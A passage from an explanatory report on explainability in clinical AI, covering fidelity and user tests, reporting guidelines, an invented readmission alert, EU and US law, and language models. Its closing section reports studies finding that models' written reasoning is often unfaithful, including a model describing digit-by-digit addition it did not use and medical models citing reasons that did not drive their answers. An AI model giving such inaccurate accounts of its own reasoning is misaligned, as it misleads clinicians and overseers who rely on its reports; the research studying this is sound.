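Fidelity is the part of interpretability with the most developed tests. Mesinovic and colleagues describe a test for health records. Researchers corrupt the feature that an explanation ranks highest, then the top two, then the top three, and plot how much the prediction changes each time. They then repeat this from the bottom of the ranking. If the explanation is faithful, the first curve should rise steeply and the second should stay nearly flat.

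Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 0.60. Corrupting the top one, two and three features lowers the risk to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30, while corrupting the bottom ones lowers it only to 0.59, 0.58 and 0.56. An early set of guidelines for medical imaging, *FUTURE-AI* (2021), suggests summarising such a curve by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop over all the steps:

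AOPC = [d₀ + d₁ + … + d_L] / (L + 1), where d_k = f(x) − f(x with k features corrupted)

For the top features this gives (0 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.175, and for the bottom features (0 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.0175. The explanation has separated the influential features from the others. (Some features lower the risk, so corrupting them raises it. Researchers can deal with this by using the size of each change and ignoring its direction.)

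When researchers test an explanation by corrupting the input data, the result depends on how they corrupt it. If they replace a blood pressure with an impossible value, the prediction may change because the training data contained no such patient, not because blood pressure mattered to the original prediction. It is safer to try several kinds of corruption and to compare the explanation's ranking of the inputs with a random one.

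Mesinovic and colleagues also recommend synthetic data, and mention datasets modelled on UK Biobank and on the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds the records of millions of UK patients. Researchers generate artificial patients whose outcomes depend on known factors, train a model on them, and check whether the explanation identifies those factors. The known factors give researchers an answer to compare the explanation with, but they describe the data, which may differ from what the model has learned. If the model has learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation should show the shortcut and would fail the test. Researchers therefore need to establish what the model has learned before they conclude that the explanation is wrong.

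Evaluators can test stability by repeating the explanation under slightly different conditions. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, suggest resampling the data many times, for example taking 70% of the records each time, and reporting how much each feature's rank and contribution vary. Retraining the model from different random starting points is slower but more thorough. Stability is of little use without fidelity, because a chart that always named age as the main reason would be stable even if the model relied on other features.

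Some aspects of explainability still lack a good measure. In 2020, Markus and colleagues found no established metrics for clarity or for example-based explanations. In August 2026, *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* reported that no validated instrument measures both an explanation's fidelity and its clinical relevance.

### Testing with the people who will use it

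The easiest way to test user experience is with a questionnaire. Combi and colleagues describe a system for predicting whether breast cancer will return, which 32 oncologists rated positively. A questionnaire can collect such opinions, but it cannot show whether the oncologists understood the explanations. Combi and colleagues also describe a system that encourages people to live more healthily. Its developers ran separate tests of its usability, the correctness of its explanations and their effect.

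Evaluators can test understanding by asking questions that have right answers. They might ask a nurse which event the score predicts, or which of two patients would have a lower risk if their blood results were normal. They can then have her make decisions about simulated cases, some with the prediction alone and some with the prediction and its explanation. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanations in medical imaging, recommends measuring how accuracy, confidence and time to a decision change when the explanation is added.

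Some of the simulated advice has to be wrong, and evaluators should report those cases separately. Suppose two nurses each decide on 40 cases, with correct advice in 30 and wrong advice in 10. One follows 27 of the correct recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones. The other follows 21 of the correct ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Both make the right decision in 29 cases, but they need different help, because the first accepts nearly everything while the second is good at spotting errors but too sceptical of good advice. Advice that is wrong a quarter of the time may make people more suspicious than they would be on a ward, so the test can underestimate overreliance.

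Few studies evaluate clinical systems against the wide definition. Of the 62 studies covered by *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 12 had clinicians review the explanations, six simulated clinical tasks, five used questionnaires on matters such as trust, and three tried a prototype in a clinical dashboard or record system.

Brankovic and colleagues also want clinicians to rate explanations on four-point scales for relevance, coherence and actionability. Their example of an unhelpful feature is a long hospital stay, which is associated with a higher risk of deterioration but gives staff nothing to act on. They advise showing users only features that are highly relevant and actionable, with others as optional context. This conflicts with fidelity, because if length of stay contributed most to a patient's score, a chart without it would be easier to act on but would misrepresent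 the prediction. A developer could put such features on a separate line so that the nurse knows they contributed to the score.

### Testing the data, the problem and fairness

An evaluator can test data provenance by choosing a value on a chart and tracing it to its source. The developers should be able to say who recorded the value, when and in what unit, and what the software does if it is missing. The share of inputs they can trace is only a rough measure of completeness, because one gap can matter more than twenty others, as the zero heart rates in the pneumonia data did.

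The way a system combines its data needs a separate test. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* (Pan, 2026) describes three ways to combine scans, records and other sources. Joining all the inputs at the start makes the model sensitive to missing data and differences of scale. Having the model learn from each source separately and then relate them takes more data and computing power. Combining the finished predictions of separate models handles missing data better but may miss patterns that run across sources. Pan recommends choosing the method in advance and testing it by removing one source at a time, checking calibration and validating the model externally. If removing the clinical notes changes nothing, the developers can leave them out and have less to explain.

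A panel of clinicians and patients can judge whether developers chose the right problem, which no formula can show. The panel can review a one-sentence statement of what the model predicts, a list of cases that the label includes and excludes, and the decision that depends on the prediction. Doctors can then read a random sample of records and count how often the label disagrees with what happened to the patient. The count shows how well the label stands in for the actual outcome, but the panel still has to judge whether that is good enough for the decision.

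To assess fairness, evaluators need error rates and calibration for each patient group, with enough patients in each to tell a real gap from chance. They should also repeat the fidelity test and the comprehension questions for each group, since an explanation may work less well for some patients than for others.

### What the guidelines cover

No single guideline includes all these tests. The main ones have different purposes, and two of them concern only what researchers should report.

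TRIPOD+AI, a guideline by Collins and colleagues, has 27 items divided into 52 sub-items. Researchers who follow it report where the data came from, how they prepared the data and handled missing values, the exact outcome and time horizon, and why they chose that outcome. They also report known health inequalities, any methods they used to address fairness, performance in important subgroups, and the intended users and the expertise those users need. None of the items is about explaining predictions. Collins and colleagues say the checklist does not measure quality and refer readers to a separate tool, PROBAST, for that. A team could therefore comply fully while reporting that it had used no methods to address fairness.

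DECIDE-AI (Vasey, 2022) is for early, small-scale evaluations in live care. It has 27 items, agreed by 151 experts from 18 countries. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Its developers considered interpretability but left it out, because a system may have clinical value whether or not people can interpret it. *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released* adds that the developers omitted users' trust because there is no accepted way to measure it.

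So the two reporting guidelines cover much of what Mesinovic and colleagues add to interpretability, but not interpretability itself.

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond reporting and sets out 30 practices for building, testing and running medical AI. Lekadir and colleagues worked with a consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries and grouped the practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. According to *ESR Essentials*, the first practice under universality is to define the intended use and the users' requirements. A developer who followed all six principles would deal with nearly everything in the wide definition, but only part of it falls under "explainability".

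The Clinical XAI Guidelines, which Weina Jin and colleagues wrote for medical images, are much narrower. Their five criteria are understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness, informative plausibility and computational efficiency. Brankovic and colleagues object that these guidelines apply to only one type of data and do not assess effectiveness in real care. Their own 14-item checklist, CLIX-M, covers more types of data but still concentrates on explanations.

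| Guideline | Interpretability | User experience | Data | Problem | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | No | Names users and their skills | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DECIDE-AI | Left out deliberately | Yes | Inputs during live use | Intended use | Briefly |
| FUTURE-AI | Yes | Under usability | Mainly under traceability and robustness | Under universality | Yes |
| Clinical XAI Guidelines | Yes | Understanding and relevance | No | No | No |
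| CLIX-M | Yes | Clinicians' ratings | Only a caution about quality | Purpose of the explanation only | Using explanations to look for bias |

Published studies follow the reporting guidelines poorly. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that machine learning studies met 28% of TRIPOD+AI on average, while studies using conventional statistics met 38% of the older TRIPOD. Both figures are low, but the comparison puts the machine learning studies at a disadvantage because TRIPOD+AI is a different checklist and did not exist during the first years of the pandemic.

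Researchers seem to report what a model predicts much more reliably than what someone would need to know to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 cancer studies, average compliance with TRIPOD+AI was 60%. All 28 studies defined their outcome, but compliance averaged only 23% for the items on handling poor data and on what users have to do. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* found that no study met all the criteria for usability in current care, and that 52% did not report whether any data were missing.

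For DECIDE-AI, the bigger problem may be that there are few studies to report. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found six eligible studies evaluating such systems among 5,987 search results. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* points out that "early live clinical evaluation" is less well defined for AI than the stages of a drug trial, so researchers may not agree on when the guideline applies.

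### An invented readmission alert

Suppose a hospital is considering an alert that estimates each patient's risk of unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. If the risk is above 0.30, a nurse calls the patient two days after discharge. A SHAP chart shows the nurse the three main reasons for the score. The hospital tests all five components.

| Component | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Corrupt the top three features, then three random ones; repeat the explanations on resampled data | The risk changes by 0.18 on average, against 0.03; the top feature stays the same for 93% of patients |
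| User experience | Twenty discharge nurses answer factual questions and decide on 40 cases, 10 of them with wrong advice | 88% of answers are correct; the charts do not make nurses follow more wrong advice |
| Data | Trace every input; test the model at a second hospital | The developers can trace 27 of 30 inputs; the AUC is 0.74 at the first hospital and 0.72 at the second |
| Problem | Nurses, doctors and former patients review the label; a doctor checks 200 records | The label counts only returns to the same hospital |
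| Fairness | Compare the share of readmissions caught in two groups of patients | 70% in both groups |

Four of the results look good, but the label counts patients as having stayed well if they go to another hospital or die at home. Nobody would have learned this from the charts. The external test did not reveal it either, because the second hospital also counted only its own returning patients.

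The bad label also undermines the good result for fairness. Suppose 100 patients in each group are readmitted to a hospital within 30 days. In group A, 90 of them return to the hospital that discharged them. In group B, whose members live further away, only 60 do. The alert catches 70% of these returns in both groups, which is 63 patients in group A and 42 in group B. It catches only 30% of the returns to other hospitals (3 of 10 and 12 of 40), because in training those patients counted as staying well. In total, it catches 66 of 100 readmissions in group A and 54 in group B, a gap of 12 percentage points that the hospital's measurement missed.

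The developers could change the text on the screen from "risk of readmission" to "risk of return to this hospital". The nurses would then understand the score correctly, which would be enough if explainability only required explaining the problem. But the alert would still miss too many patients in group B. To fix that, the developers would need regional records and a new label, and the hospital would have to repeat most of the tests.

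### An average or five separate results?

If a hospital compares systems by a single average score, the average can hide a serious fault. Suppose it scores the alert out of 100 and gives it 95 for interpretability, 88 for user experience, 90 for data, 20 for the problem and 92 for fairness. The average is 77. A rival alert that scores 75 on every component has no serious fault but a lower average. If the pass mark is 70, both pass, and the hospital buys the alert with the wrong label because its average is higher.

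Averaging lets a better chart make up for a worse label, but a nurse with a clearer chart would still be misled by the label. Brankovic and colleagues make a similar point about their ratings of relevance, coherence and actionability. They say that each captures something distinct, so a total is meaningful only as an overall impression. A geometric mean, which penalizes low scores more, would give the first alert 67 and the rival 75. That ranks them correctly but still doesn't show what to repair. The hospital would do better to keep the five results separate and set a minimum for each.

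Setting five minimums has a cost. If 80% of systems pass each test and the results are independent, the share that pass all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

If 80% of systems passed each of five tests and the results were independent, about two-thirds of systems would fail at least one. In practice the results are unlikely to be independent. The share passing all five could be as high as 80%, if the same careful teams pass every test, or as low as zero, if no system fails more than one. Some failures will also be errors. If each test independently fails 5% of good systems by mistake, about 23% of the systems that deserve to pass all five will fail at least one.

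A strict rule can do harm, because some of the systems that fail would have helped patients. But a failed test can lead to a repair instead of a rejection, and some failures are more serious than others. The wrong label in the readmission alert matters whatever the other results are, while the three inputs that its developers cannot trace may not matter if removing them barely changes the predictions.

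Running the quickest tests first can reduce the work of evaluation. If 80% of systems pass each of the five tests, independently of the others, then out of 100 systems, 80 would reach the second test, 64 the third, 51 the fourth and 41 the fifth. A hospital or regulator that starts with the label review, which takes a few meetings, and ends with the clinician study, which takes months, would run 41 clinician studies instead of 100. Starting with the label review also avoids measuring accuracy and fairness against the wrong outcome.

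### Who should judge?

Developers and clinicians look for different things in an explanation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers by Bienefeld and colleagues. The developers cared most about interpreting the model, treated the training data as the source of truth and hoped to find new patterns. The clinicians wanted clinically plausible explanations, prioritized the individual patient's circumstances and relied on established medical knowledge.

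Brankovic and colleagues divide the work accordingly. Clinicians judge whether explanations fit clinical reasoning and support safe decisions, data scientists judge whether they are technically sound, and regulators review the documentation. This is sensible, but clinicians' ratings of coherence cannot replace a fidelity test. In the respiratory failure trial, heat maps correctly showed that a biased model was relying on bone density. A clinician would have rated those maps as irrelevant to pneumonia, even though the fault was in the model and not the explanation. A misleading chart that listed fever and cough would have scored better.

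Researchers who grade their own explanations may also conclude too much. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a 2026 study of blood glucose prediction, applied CLIX-M to its own results. Practising clinicians reviewed the model's reasoning, and the researchers looked for support in the medical literature. They concluded that the patterns reflected mechanisms rather than coincidental correlations. Agreement with clinicians and earlier papers makes a pattern plausible but does not show that it is causal. Brankovic and colleagues themselves warn that popular explanation methods show only correlations. An independent evaluator would probably have been more cautious.

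Patients are the easiest group to leave out. When experts voted on the contents of TRIPOD+AI, the item on patient and public involvement received 69% agreement, below the 70% threshold. The steering group kept it for further discussion, and it is now in the checklist. Patients would have been useful judges of the readmission alert's label, because any who had gone to a different hospital would have known that this happens.

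Independent judges should also rate some of the same systems so that the hospital can see how often they agree. The 2023 survey gave an Alzheimer's study two contradictory sets of marks, which shows that even a yes-or-no check can produce different results when repeated.

### When should the tests take place?

The panel should review the problem before anyone builds a model, because changing the label later can mean starting again. Developers can check provenance while they assemble the data, and fidelity once they have trained the model. They should involve users throughout. Chen and colleagues warn that developers who consult users only once may ask irrelevant questions and get no chance to correct their conclusions.

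Tests with users often come only after a model has proved accurate. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, advises against waiting and recommends recording how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations as part of evaluating outcomes. The DECIDE-AI guideline suits the first live tests. For larger trials, SPIRIT-AI covers the plan and CONSORT-AI covers the report.

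If nurses misread the chart in the first week of live testing, the developers will want to change it, but then the results from before and after the change describe different systems. DECIDE-AI reports mixed opinions on this and makes no recommendation. A reasonable compromise is to allow changes in an early phase, then freeze the system and collect the results the hospital will use to decide whether to adopt it.

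Evaluation has to continue after adoption, since a new laboratory machine or a change in discharge policy can make earlier results out of date. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* lists practices from FUTURE-AI for this stage, including quality control of inputs and outputs, regular audits for declining performance, and logs of predictions and clinical decisions. Pan recommends logging each override along with the patient's later outcome. For the readmission alert, the hospital could use such a log to check whether nurses were right to skip a call. The log would not cover patients who never triggered an alert, so the hospital would have to sample them separately.

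### Matching the tests to the risk

Lekadir and colleagues describe FUTURE-AI as "risk-informed", meaning that the effort put into evaluation should depend on what could go wrong. A tool that suggests appointment times probably does not need a trial in which users are given wrong advice, but a model that influences treatment in intensive care needs every test.

The readmission alert falls somewhere between the two. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary telephone call, while a missed patient gets the care that everyone received before the alert existed. The hospital could reasonably accept a smaller user study and a few untraced inputs if it corrects the label and measures the gap between groups again.

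That judgement holds only while the score is used for telephone calls. A hospital short of beds might start using the same score to decide who can go home early. A low score would then expose a patient to harm, and the patients with misleadingly low scores would include those who tend to go to another hospital when they fall ill. The model and its charts would be unchanged, but the hospital would need to review the problem again and test the alert with the doctors who make discharge decisions.

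## What does the law require to be explained?

Most of these tests are optional for hospitals, but the law requires developers and hospitals to disclose some information. Lawmakers and regulators in the European Union and the United States ask for most of what Mesinovic and colleagues include in explainability, but they usually call it transparency and keep the word "explanation" mainly for the reasons behind a decision about one person. Much of what they ask for is either advice or law that does not apply yet, and the most detailed US requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

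### A right to the logic involved

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the likely consequences. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, a non-binding part of the text.

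The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from her personal data to that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow them. The Court suggested telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company considers the information a trade secret, it must show it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

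The Court suggests a counterfactual explanation. In the invented care programme, Beth could be told that she would have got a nurse if her care had cost more than $7,500 last year instead of $6,000. She could then object that her care cost less only because she lives far from a clinic. But the ruling does not clearly entitle her to know why the developers chose to predict cost, or whose insurance claims they used to train the model.

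The GDPR is close in scope to the narrow definition. The explanation must describe what the system actually did (fidelity), and the person must be able to follow it.

Article 15 applies most clearly to decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. A doctor who weighs a sepsis score against her own examination makes the decision herself. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a hospital might owe patients an explanation if its staff almost always follow a score, but not if they are more sceptical of it. Both cases were about credit, so it is uncertain how far this applies to medicine.

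### Data, instructions and oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually counts as high-risk, because it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before it goes on sale.

Article 10 requires developers to account for where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and what biases they might contain. They must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who used cost to represent illness would have to write that assumption down, so this clause also covers part of the problem definition. The resulting records are mainly for regulators and assessors, and a doctor would not normally see them.

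Article 13, on transparency, covers what the "deployer", usually the hospital in medicine, receives. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give its intended purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe the training data and how well the system performs for particular groups of patients. The phrase "where appropriate" gives the developer some discretion to omit a performance gap between groups.

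Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to addressing user experience. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias. But it does not require developers to measure whether doctors understand the system or its output, so a developer might try to comply with only a well-written manual.

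None of these articles requires a SHAP chart or a heat map. Barbosa and colleagues describe the Act as technology-neutral and say explanation methods may help a developer comply but are not mandatory.

The Act does not yet impose these duties on medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out amendments that came into force in July 2026. High-risk systems in products already covered by EU product law, including medical devices, now have until 2 August 2028 to comply. Stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027, and those already on the market by then are exempt unless their developers substantially modify them. The European Commission can also limit the Act's duties where a sector's own law has equivalent AI requirements, so device makers may never have to comply with these articles in their present form. EU medical device law already requires instructions stating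 a device's purpose, intended patients and users, performance and remaining risks.

The amendments also help developers who want to check for bias. A developer cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects as sensitive data. Orrick reports that more developers and users of AI may now process such data to detect and correct bias, if it is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. The change does not require anyone to check for bias.

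### Which patients can ask for reasons?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them and that they believe harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

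Article 86 also applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include triaging emergency patients and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A medical device outside those uses is high-risk for a different reason, and Article 86 does not cover it. A patient whom an emergency triage system ranked as low priority could therefore demand an explanation, while a patient whose treatment changed because of a risk score in intensive care probably could not.

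This partly reflects the difference between allocation and treatment, although it looks arbitrary, because both listed uses determine who gets care or who gets it first.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay for high-risk systems covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes the listed systems high-risk is in the delayed part, so a hospital could argue that the right doesn't cover any systems until December 2027.

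### Explainability as a part of transparency

In the United States, the FDA reviews medical devices, including software. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends what manufacturers should tell the agency and put in the labelling. The recommendations cover the model's inputs and outputs, the data used to develop and test it, its performance in patient subgroups, its limitations, and whether users can find and understand the information. The guidance offers a model card as one possible format. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, even in final form, but the agency is likely to question a company that ignores it.

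The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had already published joint principles on transparency for such devices in June 2024. They define transparency as how well appropriate information about a device reaches the people who need it, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The words "when available" leave room for black-box devices. Explainability is how far a device's logic can be explained in a way a person can understand. The three regulators therefore recommend telling users about nearly everything in the wide definition, but they treat explainability as one part of transparency. Mesinovic and colleagues do the reverse in their abstract, treating transparency as an aspect of explainability.

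One US statute gives developers a reason to provide explanations. It excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device, and so from FDA review, if the software meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Congress seems to have assumed that doctors who can see the reasons will use them to check the advice. The trials of overreliance give little support for that assumption, and the FDA has not tested the software that avoids review on this ground.

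### The US label that ends on 28 December

The closest US counterpart to the wide definition came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but ONC reported in the Federal Register that 96% of hospitals had a certified record in 2021.

Since January 2025, developers of certified software that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users a set of facts called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, known risks, training data, performance, and how the developer will maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds out-of-scope uses and any use of demographic or social data. Users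 had to be able to reach a plain-language description from the software, on the screen or through a link.

The attributes cover the data, the problem and fairness, but not the reasons for an individual prediction. A separate part of the rule required developers to analyse and manage the risks of their tools, and listed "intelligibility" as one of those risks.

ONC has now withdrawn both parts. Its final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives its effective date as 28 December 2026. Until then, the old requirement remains law. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it removed only 14. ONC kept many of the other criteria it had proposed to remove, but it still removed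 the source attributes.

Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some pointed out that the labels' main readers had always been the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software, not doctors on a ward.

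The commenters have the better argument. If doctors did not open a label with 31 entries, that is a good reason to show them two or three facts beside the score, but it is weak evidence about whether a purchasing committee needs the rest. A hospital can still demand the attributes in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a large teaching hospital can insist on them much more easily than a small rural one.

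Losing the duty to manage risks may matter more than losing the label, because a label written before a sale cannot show what happens after it. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of Medicare, the US public insurance programme, which is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Nobody could have learned this from a description of the training data. It became known because the government kept records of the reviews and campaigners obtained related documents through a lawsuit.

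The rule against discrimination is a poor substitute for the label. It bans hospitals from discriminating through the tools they use, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital that looked only for tools that use race as an input would have missed the care programme's algorithm, although the general ban would still apply.

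### Components and instruments

| Instrument | Interpretability | User experience | Data | Problem definition | Bias and fairness | Who receives the information | What the text calls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Required | Required: the person must be able to follow it | Required for the person's own data only | Partly: the consequences for the person | Absent | The person, on request | Information about the logic; "explanation" in the 2025 ruling |
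| AI Act, Article 10 (devices from August 2028) | Absent | Absent | Required | Partly: what the data are meant to measure | Required | Mainly regulators and assessors | Data governance |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (devices from August 2028) | Required, by any method | Required, but with no test of understanding | Where appropriate | Required: intended purpose | Where appropriate | The hospital and its overseers | Transparency; human oversight |
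| AI Act, Article 86 (listed uses only) | Required: main elements of the decision | Required: "clear and meaningful" | Absent | Partly: the system's role in the decision | Absent | The affected person, on request | Explanation |
| FDA draft guidance | Partly: inputs and outputs | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | The FDA, and users through labelling | Transparency |
| FDA, Health Canada and MHRA principles | Recommended when available | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Users, patients and others | Transparency, with explainability as a part |
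| US source attributes (until 28 December 2026) | Absent for individual predictions | Required: plain language | Required | Required: intended use | Required | Users of certified software | Source attributes |

The two provisions that give individuals a right to reasons do not cover the training data or fairness. The documents that cover those subjects go mostly to institutions, and the broadest ones are only recommendations. A developer who followed the wide sense of "explainable" would do more than any binding provision in the table requires.

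### From the hospital to the patient

Suppose the sepsis alarm that misses more cases in group B than in group A goes on sale in Europe after August 2028. If its maker considers the gap appropriate to mention, the figures go into the instructions, which the hospital's purchasing department receives. Article 13 does not require the figures to appear on the doctor's screen. For doctors to learn about the gap, someone at the hospital has to find the figures, recognise that they matter in a ward with many patients from group B, and summarise them in a sentence that a doctor will read during a night shift.

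Lawmakers have practical reasons for ending the duty to explain at the hospital. An inspector can check whether a document exists far more easily than whether a doctor has understood it, and developers do not know how each hospital trains its staff. But the law could require more than documents without regulating every conversation. A regulator could require developers to report what share of intended users correctly answered factual questions about the system, much as they report its accuracy.

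Patients the alarm misses have the least protection. A woman in group B whose sepsis went unnoticed could not use Article 86, because the alarm is a medical device outside the listed uses. She would also struggle to use the GDPR. Both rights depend on an identifiable decision, and in her case the alarm did not sound, so nobody knew there was anything to explain.

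## Does the wide definition work for language models?

A sepsis alarm has a fixed list of inputs, one outcome and a stated purpose, so a hospital knows what to ask the alarm's maker. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text and can answer almost any question in ordinary language. One doctor may use it to draft a discharge letter and another to suggest a diagnosis. In *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) apply their idea of explainability to these models.

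### The definition in 2025

The article takes its definitions from the 2023 survey but shortens the main one. It defines an explainable system as one that is transparent and interpretable, and whose decisions people can evaluate for bias and fairness. The shorter definition omits user experience, data integration and problem definition, although some of each could come under transparency, which still covers a system's motivation, design and implementation.

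Mesinovic and colleagues nevertheless claim that "interpretability is no longer enough". Their argument is partly legal, since they expect regulators to want clinicians to understand the medically relevant factors behind an output. On the technical side, they write that heat maps and feature attributions fail on models this complex, and that the same question can produce a different answer each time. This variation matters less than it seems, because developers can turn off most of the randomness.

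They suggest three kinds of evaluation. The first is a usability study, in which clinicians judge whether a model's reasons are clear and faithful. The second is a functional test, which uses prompts to check whether explanations match the source data or guidelines. The third measures fidelity by comparing an explanation with a reference answer. For example, if a model recommends a blood pressure drug, evaluators could check its reasons against the guidelines of NICE, the body that advises the health service in England.

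The NICE check is useful, but it does not measure fidelity. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness (another word for fidelity) from truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts, and from plausibility, which is how convincing the audience finds an explanation. A model might choose a drug because the doctor's question mentioned it first, then produce a textbook justification. That justification would agree with the guidelines and satisfy clinicians, so it could pass all three evaluations.

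The article also proposes introducing language models in four phases, with more explanation as the risk rises.

| Phase | Use | Risk | Explanation | Example given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes and discharge summaries | Low | Basic traceability | Verily's clinical note software |
| 2 | Patient education, appointment summaries | Moderate | Adapted to the patient's literacy | Babylon Health's chatbot |
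| 3 | Decision support with a clinician in charge | High | Step-by-step reasons checked against guidelines | Google's Med-PaLM 2 |
| 4 | Autonomous triage and treatment suggestions | Very high | Full transparency, auditability and changing risks | None |

Some of the article's examples are out of date. Babylon Health collapsed in 2023, two years before the article came out. Med-PaLM 2 also dates from 2023, and Google has since released newer medical models such as MedGemma. The article also presents Cohere's Command-R, a 2024 model, as a sign that language models might become able to reason, mainly because it can look up documents and cite them.

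The statement that language models "still have not attained the ability for complex reasoning" is also out of date. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, describes newer models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, that developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. But a model that can reason through a hard case may still give a misleading account of how it did so.

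### Do the written reasons match the answer?

A chain of thought is the series of steps that a model writes out before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a faithful one. Each step must make a difference, the conclusion must depend on the steps, nothing important may be missing, and the steps must be sound. They cite research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it relied partly on remembered patterns for numbers of about that size. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying.

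Many medical researchers assume that a language model's written reasoning steps show how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chains of thought, and checked the medical ones by hand. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or the safety argument would fail if the written reasoning were unfaithful.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to quote the part of the question that each step of its reasoning relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

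Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 questions. One question described a newborn with facial abnormalities and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited both, but its answer changed only when the researchers removed the heart defect. Overall, 23% of the clinical concepts that models cited passed this test. The figure was 21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

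A simpler explanation is that an answer can stay the same after a real reason is removed, because the remaining reasons are enough to support it. If a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical heart trace and a raised troponin, a doctor who loses any one of these facts will still diagnose a heart attack, even though all three were real reasons. Easy questions, which models usually get right, tend to have several such clues. Some models also change their answers when the question stays the same. One of the six gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeated runs, so some of its answers might have changed with nothing removed. Both studies' estimates of how many stated reasons are real are therefore likely to be wrong.

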